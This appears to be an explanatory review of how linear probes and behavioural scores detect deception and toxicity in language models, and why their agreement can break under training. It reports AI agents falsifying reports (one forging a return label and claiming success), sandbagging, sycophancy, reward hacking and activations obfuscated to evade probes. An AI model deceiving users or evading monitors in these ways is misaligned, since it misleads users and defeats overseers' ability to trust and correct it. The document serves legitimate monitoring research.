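# When internal probes and model behaviour come apart under optimisation

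## What probes and behavioural scores measure

Researchers have two broad ways of checking whether a language model deceives its users, insults them or does something else its developers want to prevent. They can judge what the model writes or does, which gives a behavioural score. They can also use a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether such behaviour is present from the numbers the model computes while it processes text. On ordinary test data the two often agree, and researchers commonly take this as a sign that both measure the same thing. But if a developer then trains the model further in a way that favours low probe scores, good-looking behaviour or both, either measure may change without the other.

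### Activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then computes another list of the same length and adds it to the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. These numbers, and others that the model computes along the way, are its activations.

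When a model's weights are fixed, its activations depend only on the input text. Gao (2026) concludes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the activations therefore contain no information about an outcome beyond what the full input contains. This means a probe has no separate source of information about hidden intentions. It can still be useful, because extracting a property from the activations may be much easier or take much less computation than extracting it from the text.

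Because of this dependence, training can change a probe score in two ways. The model may write different text (an output change), or its new weights may encode the same text differently (a representation change). Either can happen without the other. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A probe trained before the rotation would then read a direction that no longer represents what it did before. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact rotation, but the example shows that different activations can produce the same behaviour.

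### A linear probe, step by step

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

1. Collect texts and label each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations at one fixed layer, here one from the middle of the stack.
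3. Reduce the activations of all the tokens to a single vector *h*, for instance by averaging.
4. Use logistic regression to find a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* such that the score σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) comes as close as possible to the labels. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Choose a threshold τ and flag every text whose score exceeds it.

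If activations had only two dimensions, with *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, a text with *h* = (2, −1) would score σ(3 − 0.5 − 1) = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag it. The vector *w* is a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far along that direction the text's activations lie, so changes perpendicular to *w* don't affect the score.

Researchers choose which tokens and layers to probe and what form the probe takes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) takes the activation from the last token of the response, on the reasoning that the model has by then committed to an honest or deceptive answer, and fits a probe at every layer. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, average the activations over all the tokens the model generates and keep the layer whose probe does best on validation data.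 Some probes are non-linear and replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

The labels matter at least as much as any of this, because they determine what the probe learns to predict. Wehner and Fritz had a small model, Gemma-3-1B, respond to toxic comments and used a separate text classifier to rate the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1. Responses rated 0.5 or above became the toxic examples for the probe. The probe therefore learned to predict the classifier's labels, including the mistaken ones.

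### Behavioural scores

A person, a program or another model can assign a behavioural score. Human readers can rate answers for honesty. A program can check a fact about the world. In AgentDojo, a test suite that plants hostile instructions in material an AI agent reads, the score records whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. Kramár and colleagues also tried giving a language model a text and a detection prompt and having it return a verdict. Wehner and Fritz likewise use a model, a specialised toxicity classifier. Their headline measure, the toxicity rate, is the share of responses to 100 fresh toxic prompts that the classifier rates 0.5 or higher.

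Any behavioural score can be wrong, including those that look objective. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recounts a case in which GPT-4's accuracy on a test of reasoning about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object in the story lay on a box instead of in it. A score like that depends on the wording of the test as well as on the model. Behavioural scores therefore need to be checked for errors, just as probes do.

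### Rankings and thresholds

The usual measure of how well a probe agrees with labels is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For example, a probe might score three deceptive responses at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These form twelve pairs of one deceptive and one honest response. The deceptive response scores higher in ten of them (four for 0.9, three each for 0.7 and 0.4), so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags two of the three deceptive responses, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the four honest ones, a false positive rate of 25%.

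If training halves every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the highest score falls to 0.45, below the old threshold, so the probe flags nothing. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is a good measure of whether the information is present but a poor guide to whether an alarm would go off. Gao reports an extreme case from AgentDojo, where a probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. Gao also tested the probe on cases that each covered ten attempts at a task, with a threshold set in advance to allow false alarms on 5% of cases. The probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and labels the test as having too little support, so the exact figure should not carry much weight. The gap between ranking and detection is still real, and results after training need to include both the AUROC and the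 detection rate at a fixed threshold.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

Deception and toxicity are what psychologists call constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Psychologists' standard answer to this problem dates from the 1950s.

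Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observe that every test combines a trait with a method. A score on an anxiety questionnaire reflects both the person's anxiety and their habits in filling in questionnaires, and one measurement cannot separate the two. If a very different method produces the same result, the method is less likely to explain it. This agreement is called convergent validity. They compare it to binocular vision. From a single fixed viewpoint, a distorted room can look the same as a normal one because many shapes would cast the same image, and a second viewpoint rules most of them out.

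When a probe and a human reader make independent errors, their agreement is more reliable than either verdict alone. In an idealised case where each is independently wrong on 10% of responses, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so when they agree they are right about 99% of the time. If both react to swear words, however, their mistakes coincide and their agreement adds little.

Two measures can be more or less independent. Campbell and Fiske place reliability (agreement between methods that are as similar as possible) at one end of a continuum and validity (agreement between methods that are as different as possible) at the other. Two probes on the same layer, with training data from the same source, are near the reliability end. A probe and a human reader are further apart. Wehner and Fritz's probe and toxicity rate fall somewhere in between, because the same text classifier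 supplied the probe's labels and the scores for the toxicity rate, which accounts for some of their agreement.

Besides converging with other measures of the same thing, a measure should have discriminant validity, which means that it does not correlate with things it is supposed to differ from. Campbell and Fiske give an example from a 1937 study of drives in rats. Hunger and thirst measured on the same activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each correlated with itself on a retest. Hunger on the wheel and hunger in an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48, so the wheel was largely measuring how rats behave on wheels. A deception probe could fail in the same way by tracking a style of writing, so *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also tests its probes on honest and deceptive text written in the style of a pirate, Shakespeare and six other voices. Lin asks for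 convergent and discriminant evidence whenever a study makes claims about the properties of a language model itself.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations, which they call a nomological network. Some of these relations connect the construct to things we can observe, and others connect it to other constructs. For deception, the network might include the predictions that probe scores rise when a model has something to gain from misleading the user, fall when the same model gives a plain answer to a plain question, and stay the same when only the tone changes. Each correct prediction adds some confidence that the probe measures deception. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the probe, the theory or the experiment, and the failure alone does not show which. Even in psychology,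 few people do this work thoroughly, and Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn against assuming that the criterion is better than the test. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly matched how hot things felt to the touch, but its readings were so much more consistent that they stopped using touch as the criterion. In principle, a probe could likewise become a better measure than the behavioural labels used to develop it. So a disagreement between the two does not automatically count against the probe, though we would need a good deal of other evidence before trusting the probe over the labels.

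### Agreement under pressure

Cronbach and Meehl discuss a case very similar to that of probes. Suppose coaching raises pupils' scores on a test of intellectual functioning. If their test-taking improves but their schoolwork doesn't, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning, however well it tracked schoolwork among pupils who had no coaching. Training a model is a form of coaching, so the rest of the evidence has to show whether agreement between probes and behaviour without optimisation pressure predicts agreement under it.

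Pressure can come from several kinds of training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example texts. Preference learning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Text is on-policy if the model under study generated it and off-policy otherwise.

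The last two methods often include a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In reinforcement learning the model then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where the reference model is usually a copy from before the training and β sets the price of moving away from it. Direct preference optimisation, the method of preference learning that Wehner and Fritz use, has the same trade-off built in, and they set β to 0.1. The penalty compares the probabilities that the two models give to outputs. It puts no direct charge on a change in activations that leaves those probabilities alone.

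To find out what happened to a probe, researchers compare versions of it. They fit a frozen probe before training and apply it unchanged afterwards. They fit a held-out probe separately and never use it in the training signal, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to defeat it. They fit a retrained probe afresh on the model's activations after training. If the retrained probe works where the frozen one fails, the property is still readable but its representation has moved. Wehner and Fritz report results for all three.

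After training, a probe score and a behavioural score can be related in four ways. Convergence means that the scores still agree, and decoupling means that they no longer do.

| Probe score | Bad behaviour | Relation | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | Agreement | The training left the property in place and the probe still detects it. |
| Low | Absent | Agreement | The training removed the property, or both measures now miss it. |
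| Low | Present | Decoupling | The activations are obfuscated: the probe scores them as clean although the property is there. |
| High | Absent | Decoupling | The probe gives a false alarm, or the property persists inside the model and did not show in the tested outputs. |

When a probe serves as a safeguard, the most dangerous result is a low score while the model is behaving badly, because the probe raises no alarm. A low score with no apparent bad behaviour is the result developers hope for, but it is also suspect if they used both the probe and the behavioural score in training. Training can improve both scores without improving the model's behaviour much more generally, and only a test kept out of training would show this.

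## How well probes and behaviour agree before optimisation

To judge whether training a model breaks the agreement between probes and behaviour, we need to know how well they agreed beforehand. Most of the evidence concerns deception. Reported AUROCs for deception probes range from 0.12 to 0.999, and a good part of that spread comes from how closely the test cases resemble the probe's training data.

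### The strongest results

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. The training examples come in pairs that differ only in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. As described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the method, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same true fact as the model's reply under both prompts. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained only on a fragment such as "The blue whale is the", which could still end truthfully or falsely. They then use logistic regression to predict which prompt preceded the reply. Because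 the reply is identical within a pair, the probe has to rely on how the prompt changed the activations, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that this change should reflect the model's intention to finish the sentence deceptively.

Although the probe was fitted to half-finished facts, it also worked on strategic deception in situations very different from trivia. In one test the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. AUROCs across the tests ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

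Later work found similar figures on other lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on honest and deceptive instruction pairs and applied it to answers that the UK AI Security Institute had collected and labelled against the model's own stated beliefs. The AUROC was 0.971 on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.932 on the answers from Gemma-3-27B.

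For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples of on-policy lies and honest answers from eight model families. Their 12 settings gave models different reasons to say something false. Some models denied abilities they had shown elsewhere, and some dropped a correct answer to agree with the user. Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read their own transcripts and answer whether they had lied. Unlike linear probes, these detectors could draw on the whole network. On kinds of lie covered in training, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95.

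Deception by an AI agent is harder to spot, because the evidence may lie many steps before the misleading statement. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, where each task included some pressure against reporting honestly. In one run, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend. The attached label was unreadable, so the agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model then compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and classified misleading reports as falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out a known problem) or equivocation (evasive wording).

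Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, a separate open-weight model, and applied their probes to its activations. Each probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the run's score is the highest of these. On 37 runs with falsification and 295 without, all by Google's Gemini models, the falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979.

This is a strong result, but it shows less about internal states than it seems to. GLM-4.7-Flash read what another model had written, so its activations can't reveal anything that the acting model computed but left out of the transcript. The two measures also share a source, because Gemini 3.8 Flash both judged the runs and wrote the synthetic dialogues that Zhang and colleagues added to the probes' training data. This puts the agreement closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's continuum.

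### What a high AUROC can hide

In AgentDecept, the detection rate depends heavily on the threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set by the share of neutral turns (steps of a run with no deception) that the probe would wrongly flag.

| False positive rate per neutral turn | Runs with falsification caught | Runs with any of the three kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
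| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

At the strictest setting, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 misses four out of five deceptive runs. The percentages are rough because there are only 37 such runs, but changing the false positive rate by one percentage point changes whether the probe catches 14 of them.

The false positive rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run, and runs average 16 turns. At 2% per turn, the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from about 2%, if the alarms cluster in a few runs, to 28%, if they occur independently (1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28). The AUROC of 0.979 limits that share to about 5%. At this threshold 16 of the 37 deceptive runs go unflagged, and any flagged honest run scores higher than all 16, so a larger share would bring the AUROC below 0.979.

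Al Zami and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested a probe on Llama-3.3-70B with questions about hazardous topics, where the model sometimes claims not to know an answer it has been shown to know. The probe usually scored these lies higher than honest answers to similar questions, with an AUROC of 0.936. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions, it flagged none of the 139 lies. Setting the threshold separately for each dataset, so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers, helped only partly. The probe then caught 32% of the lies, and the best of six detectors caught 47%.

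When deception is rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if it catches most deceptive answers. Suppose a developer screens 10,000 answers, 1% of them deceptive, using a probe with a 90% true positive rate and a 2% false positive rate. The probe would flag 90 deceptive answers and 198 honest ones.

- Of the 100 deceptive answers, the probe flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 honest answers, it flags 198.
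- That makes 288 flags, of which 90, or 31%, are right.

The probe and the labels agree on 97.9% of the answers in this example, but a probe that never flagged anything would agree with the labels on 99%. For half the flags to be right at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

If 10% of the answers were deceptive, the same probe would be right in 900 of 1,080 flags, or 83%. Test sets usually contain far more deception than a developer would expect in normal use. Hopkins and colleagues used half lies and half truths, and 11% of the runs in the test of the falsification probe were positive. How often models deceive also varies from model to model. Under AgentDecept's pressure, the judge found deception in 25% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro runs it could decide and in none of the Claude Opus 5 runs it could decide. A developer therefore needs to estimate how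 often a particular model deceives to know how far to trust a flag, because AUROC doesn't measure this.

### Other lies and other styles

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test whether a detector that works on one kind of lie works on others. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains 72,863 on-policy lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. Probes trained on instruction pairs were near chance on most of the datasets at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. On the dataset where models deny having hazardous knowledge, the benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies nearly nine times out of ten. Al Zami and colleagues got 0.936 on the same model and dataset with a similar method, but they read layer 40, in the middle of the network, instead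 of layer 20.

Al Zami and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset at a time. On average, a probe scored 0.983 on its own dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and in 6 of the 30 pairings it did worse than chance. Hopkins and colleagues saw a similar drop with their fine-tuned detectors, from 0.95 to between 0.70 and 0.75 on kinds of lie absent from training. Neither more training nor a more varied mix of lies closed the gap. Detectors transferred when the lies were similar on the surface. A detector that had learned to spot a model denying it could draw pictures out of text characters also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies failed on lies told while playing a role.

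The problem may be worse in smaller models. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training design on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Four of their five probes scored above 0.95 on a set of scenarios called AI Liar. On Roleplaying, a set of scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, their best probe scored 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on the larger model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest model size as a cause, but they also point to how the two sets are built. In AI Liar, as in the training pairs, the honest and deceptive answers use identical words and only the system prompt makes one of them deceptive, whereas in Roleplaying the prompt stays the same and the answers differ.

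A change of tone can be enough to make a probe unreliable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on plainly worded answers from four sizes of Gemma 3, and all of them had AUROCs of at least 0.998. When the models answered in the eight styles mentioned earlier, the mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the model with 4 billion parameters and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, for the one with 27 billion. A plausible reason for the difference is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes more of what the probe had learned to rely on.

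The proposed repair is to train the probe on several styles. With four of the eight styles added to the training data, the probe for the largest model scored 0.983 on the other four. Most of the improvement over the collapsed probe's 0.485 comes from a change of layer. The repaired probe reads layer 34, while the collapsed one reads layer 27. A probe at layer 34 trained only on plain text already scores 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, so the extra styles add about 0.06. That is still worth having, and the 4-billion-parameter model shows an almost identical gain. But a developer who had tested only on plain text would have had no reason to prefer layer 34, because probes at both layers look nearly perfect on plain text.

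Natarajan and colleagues tried a different remedy, replacing the general deception probe with one for each kind of deception. They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, training facts, tokens and system prompts. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other choice explained more than 3%. They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

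| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last row overstates what a developer could achieve, since the best probe for each dataset was chosen after seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues checked how much of the result was luck by choosing the best probe on half of a dataset and testing it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. They also generated new test sets for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of them but ranked among the top three probes on only 8. Specialisation helps if the developer knows which kind of deception to expect, but even the overstated score of 0.797 is well below 0.96.

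A model's activations usually contain the information needed to tell its lies from its honest answers. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But the direction in activation space that separates lies from honest answers often differs between kinds of deception, so a probe can disagree with behaviour on a new kind of lie even if the model was never trained against the probe.

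### Whether the model believed otherwise

All these figures depend on the assumption that the behavioural labels identify deception correctly. Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie when the model asserts something it believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be whatever it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. The assertion is fairly easy to check, but the belief has to be inferred from the model's other answers.

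Some datasets label an answer deceptive simply because the prompt asked for deception. In the main dataset of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers were correct, because the model had failed to lie or had not tried. The probes scored these answers just like the real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on both. They evidently responded to the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it. This might be desirable in a monitor that looks for bad intentions, but it isn't agreement with the model's behaviour.

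Natarajan and colleagues told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked it about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but a generic deception probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe aimed at overt lies scored it as honest. The generic probe also flagged a good deal of harmless fiction.

Hopkins and colleagues tried to establish what the models believed. They asked each question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and kept the cases where the answers conflicted. GPT-5 then reviewed these cases with full information about the right answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the errors were in cases of apparent sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and Hopkins and colleagues had originally labelled random changes towards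 the user's view as lies. Measured against the original labels, a perfect lie detector would have appeared wrong about a quarter of the time. However, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of cases depending on the category, with ten or fewer examples in each, and Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

Asking twice also assumes that the model's belief stays the same between the two questions. A model playing a public relations officer may represent the company's version of events as true while it plays the part, or it may represent that a character is speaking. Either way, a conflict with its neutral answer does not show that it is lying. Hopkins and colleagues give this as one reason their detectors failed on new kinds of lie, because a detector trained on such labels can do well in training by picking up on the change of context.

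The definition also leaves out intent. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a 2026 lie-detection competition called Aletheia's Quest, cites an answer that Liars' Bench counts as deceptive. The model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The last statement is false, and the model has just given the correct location, but the answer wouldn't mislead anyone who read it. If a probe gave this answer a low score for deception, the score would be marked wrong on the benchmark, although it is arguably correct.

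AgentDecept avoids most of the difficulty by labelling whether a report misleads the user, given what the agent had already seen, and not whether the agent meant to mislead. The judge may treat the agent as knowing about a tool's error message only from the turn after it appeared. These labels are easier to defend because anyone can check them against the record. If a probe agrees with them, that is evidence that it detects misleading reports, which is a weaker claim than that it detects an intention to deceive.

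### What the text alone gives away

Even with perfect labels, a probe might agree with them only because it detects what any reader of the transcript could see. To test how much of the agreement this explains, researchers give the same transcripts and labels to a text-only baseline, which is a detector with no access to the activations, and compare its AUROC and detection rate with the probe's. The baseline can be a simple classifier that counts words or a language model that scores the transcript. Only the probe's lead over the baseline is evidence that the activations contributed something.

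A weak baseline makes this test too easy. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* compared its probes with a classifier that weights words by how distinctive they are. On the smallest model, the classifier scored about 0.56 and the probe 0.999. On the two largest, the classifier fell below 0.5. These results rule out that deceptive answers simply use different vocabulary, but a reader with some general knowledge might still be able to spot false answers such as "the capital of France is Lyon", which contains no suspicious words.

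Language models make much stronger baselines. In the development phase of Aletheia's Quest, a judge that read only the transcript had a mean AUROC of 0.758, while the three baseline probes had means between 0.565 and 0.644. Some of the models in the competition had been trained to lie, which may have hurt the probes. The judge scored about 0.96 on one dataset and between 0.53 and 0.61 on the other. Access to the model's internals added about 0.02 to EleutherAI's final text-only method, raising its score from 0.926 to 0.945.

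Sometimes a single phrase distinguishes most lies from honest answers. In 125 of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, the model denies knowing the answer. It does the same in only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that classifies every denial as a lie has a true positive rate of 0.899 and a false positive rate of 0.068. The AUROC for a yes-or-no score is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate)/2, which gives 0.916. The activation probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on the same data.

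Denamganaï (2026) argues in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads just the transcript, but only on claims the transcript leaves open. One such claim is that a model knows something it denies knowing. Gao's observation that activations add nothing to the full input still holds, but it applies to someone who can run the model. A reader with only the transcript lacks the weights, which determine what the model knows.

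Al Zami and colleagues tested this by keeping only the responses to hazardous questions that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest denials. The probe's AUROC on them dropped to 0.779. Some of the remaining separation between lies and honest denials may still come from the questions, which differ between the two groups. Of 1,000 random directions in activation space, the top 2.5% scored 0.733 or more on the same responses, so the probe does better than almost all random directions, but not by much.

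A reader who sees only the text can still do better than chance at detecting false denials when the replies are identical. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma-3-27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same apology for not knowing to each. Three language models that saw only the conversations told the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They could do this because language models tend to know the same things. Whether one of the judges could answer a question itself predicted whether Gemma could, with an AUROC of about 0.82. On the hazardous questions, which are more specialised, Kretschmar and colleagues' language-model judge could not detect the lies, so the probe's 0.779 may partly reflect what the model knows. A stricter test would run a judge of this kind on the same 190 responses to show how much of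 the score comes from the questions.

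## Why a correlation can break under optimisation

In the tests described so far, the probe's score had no influence on the model. Once training rewards a low score, the model produces more of whatever the probe scores low, which can include bad behaviour the probe misses. How far we can still rely on the original agreement between probe and behaviour depends on how close it was and on how much training changes the model.

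### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The saying doesn't cover what happens to the goal the measure stood for.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models a measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. It models optimisation as keeping only the cases where *M* exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. In what the paper calls the benign case, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the remaining cases falls to zero, but *G* still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, *G* stays below its maximum however high the threshold goes, and in the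 strong case, *G* falls to its minimum.

In the benign case, the correlation weakens even though optimisation has worked, which is easy to mistake for failure. Suppose *M* and *G* are normally distributed and correlate at 0.9. Among cases more than three standard deviations above average on *M* (about one in 740), the correlation is only about 0.48. Yet those cases average almost three standard deviations above the mean on *G*, so selecting on *M* worked very well. The correlation drops because the selected cases have similar values of *M*, so their remaining differences in *G* are mostly noise. Similarly, if training stops a model from writing toxic answers, its probe scores may become similar, and a lower correlation between those scores and toxicity would not show that the training had failed.

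El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, that is, how often it takes extreme values. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest values of *M* come mostly from the discrepancy, and selecting for them achieves little. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the largest discrepancies also tend to occur where the goal is low, so the average value of the goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

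The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such errors in a trained scorer to outputs that were rare in its training data. Strong optimisation moves a model towards these outputs, and superficial features then dominate the score. Deception probes also lose accuracy on new kinds of lie and new styles of writing. But the researchers who tested this chose the new cases without regard to the probe's mistakes, whereas training favours outputs because they score well.

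### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

A correlation holds over a particular set of cases, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a reference policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, this amounts to the probabilities it gives to different responses. The true reward is what the developers want, and the proxy reward is what they can measure. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r*, where *r* is positive, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

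Requiring a positive correlation excludes proxies that were poor from the start. Comparing against the reference policy means that a disappointing result counts as hacking only if the developers would have been better off without the training.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because the two go together when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let cars already on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps stood still. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in normal driving gave no information about what would happen when the ramps were blocked.

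Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their environments. In one, they trained a language model on a small reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. With no limit on how far training could move the model from its starting behaviour, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The larger reward model is itself an imperfect standard, since they report that a language model trained hard enough could exploit it too.

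For a probe, the proxy reward would be a low probe score and the true reward the absence of the bad behaviour. The strength of the original correlation between them limits how much can go wrong, provided the model stays close enough to the reference policy.

### How much improvement the correlation guarantees

To measure the distance between the new policy and the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

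χ² = Σ (*p*_new − *p*_ref)² / *p*_ref,

where the sum runs over all possible outputs and *p*_new and *p*_ref are the probabilities that the two policies give to each. It is zero if the policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy often produces something that was rare before. The lower bound on the true gain then follows in five steps.

1. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Each now has mean 0 and variance 1 there, and their correlation is *r*. Their averages under the new policy are the proxy gain and the true gain.
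2. Subtract from the proxy the part that the true reward predicts. This leaves *D* = proxy − *r* × true. Under the reference policy *D* has mean 0 and variance 1 + *r*² − 2*r*² = 1 − *r*².
3. Under the new policy, the average of *D* is proxy gain − *r* × true gain.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √(variance × χ²), with the variance taken under the reference policy. So proxy gain − *r* × true gain ≤ √((1 − *r*²)χ²).
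5. Rearrange to get true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove this bound. *D* is the part of the proxy unrelated to the goal, and χ² limits how much of the proxy gain can come from that part.

Suppose *r* = 0.9 and training has raised the proxy reward by 0.8 standard deviations. At a distance of χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (0.8 − √0.19)/0.9 ≈ 0.40. At χ² = 4, the bound for the same proxy gain is (0.8 − √0.76)/0.9 ≈ −0.08, so the true reward might have fallen.

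Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a tighter bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They look for the worst true reward that is still consistent with the correlation, and find

true gain ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

| χ² | Minimum true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Minimum true gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
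| 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 3.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The table starts at χ² = 0.64, the smallest value that allows a proxy gain of 0.8, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ² (by the same inequality as in step 4). The tighter bound guarantees a larger gain in true reward at short distances, but both bounds reach zero at the same point, where χ² = proxy gain²/(1 − *r*²). Beyond that point, nothing the developer knows about the correlation rules out a loss of true reward.

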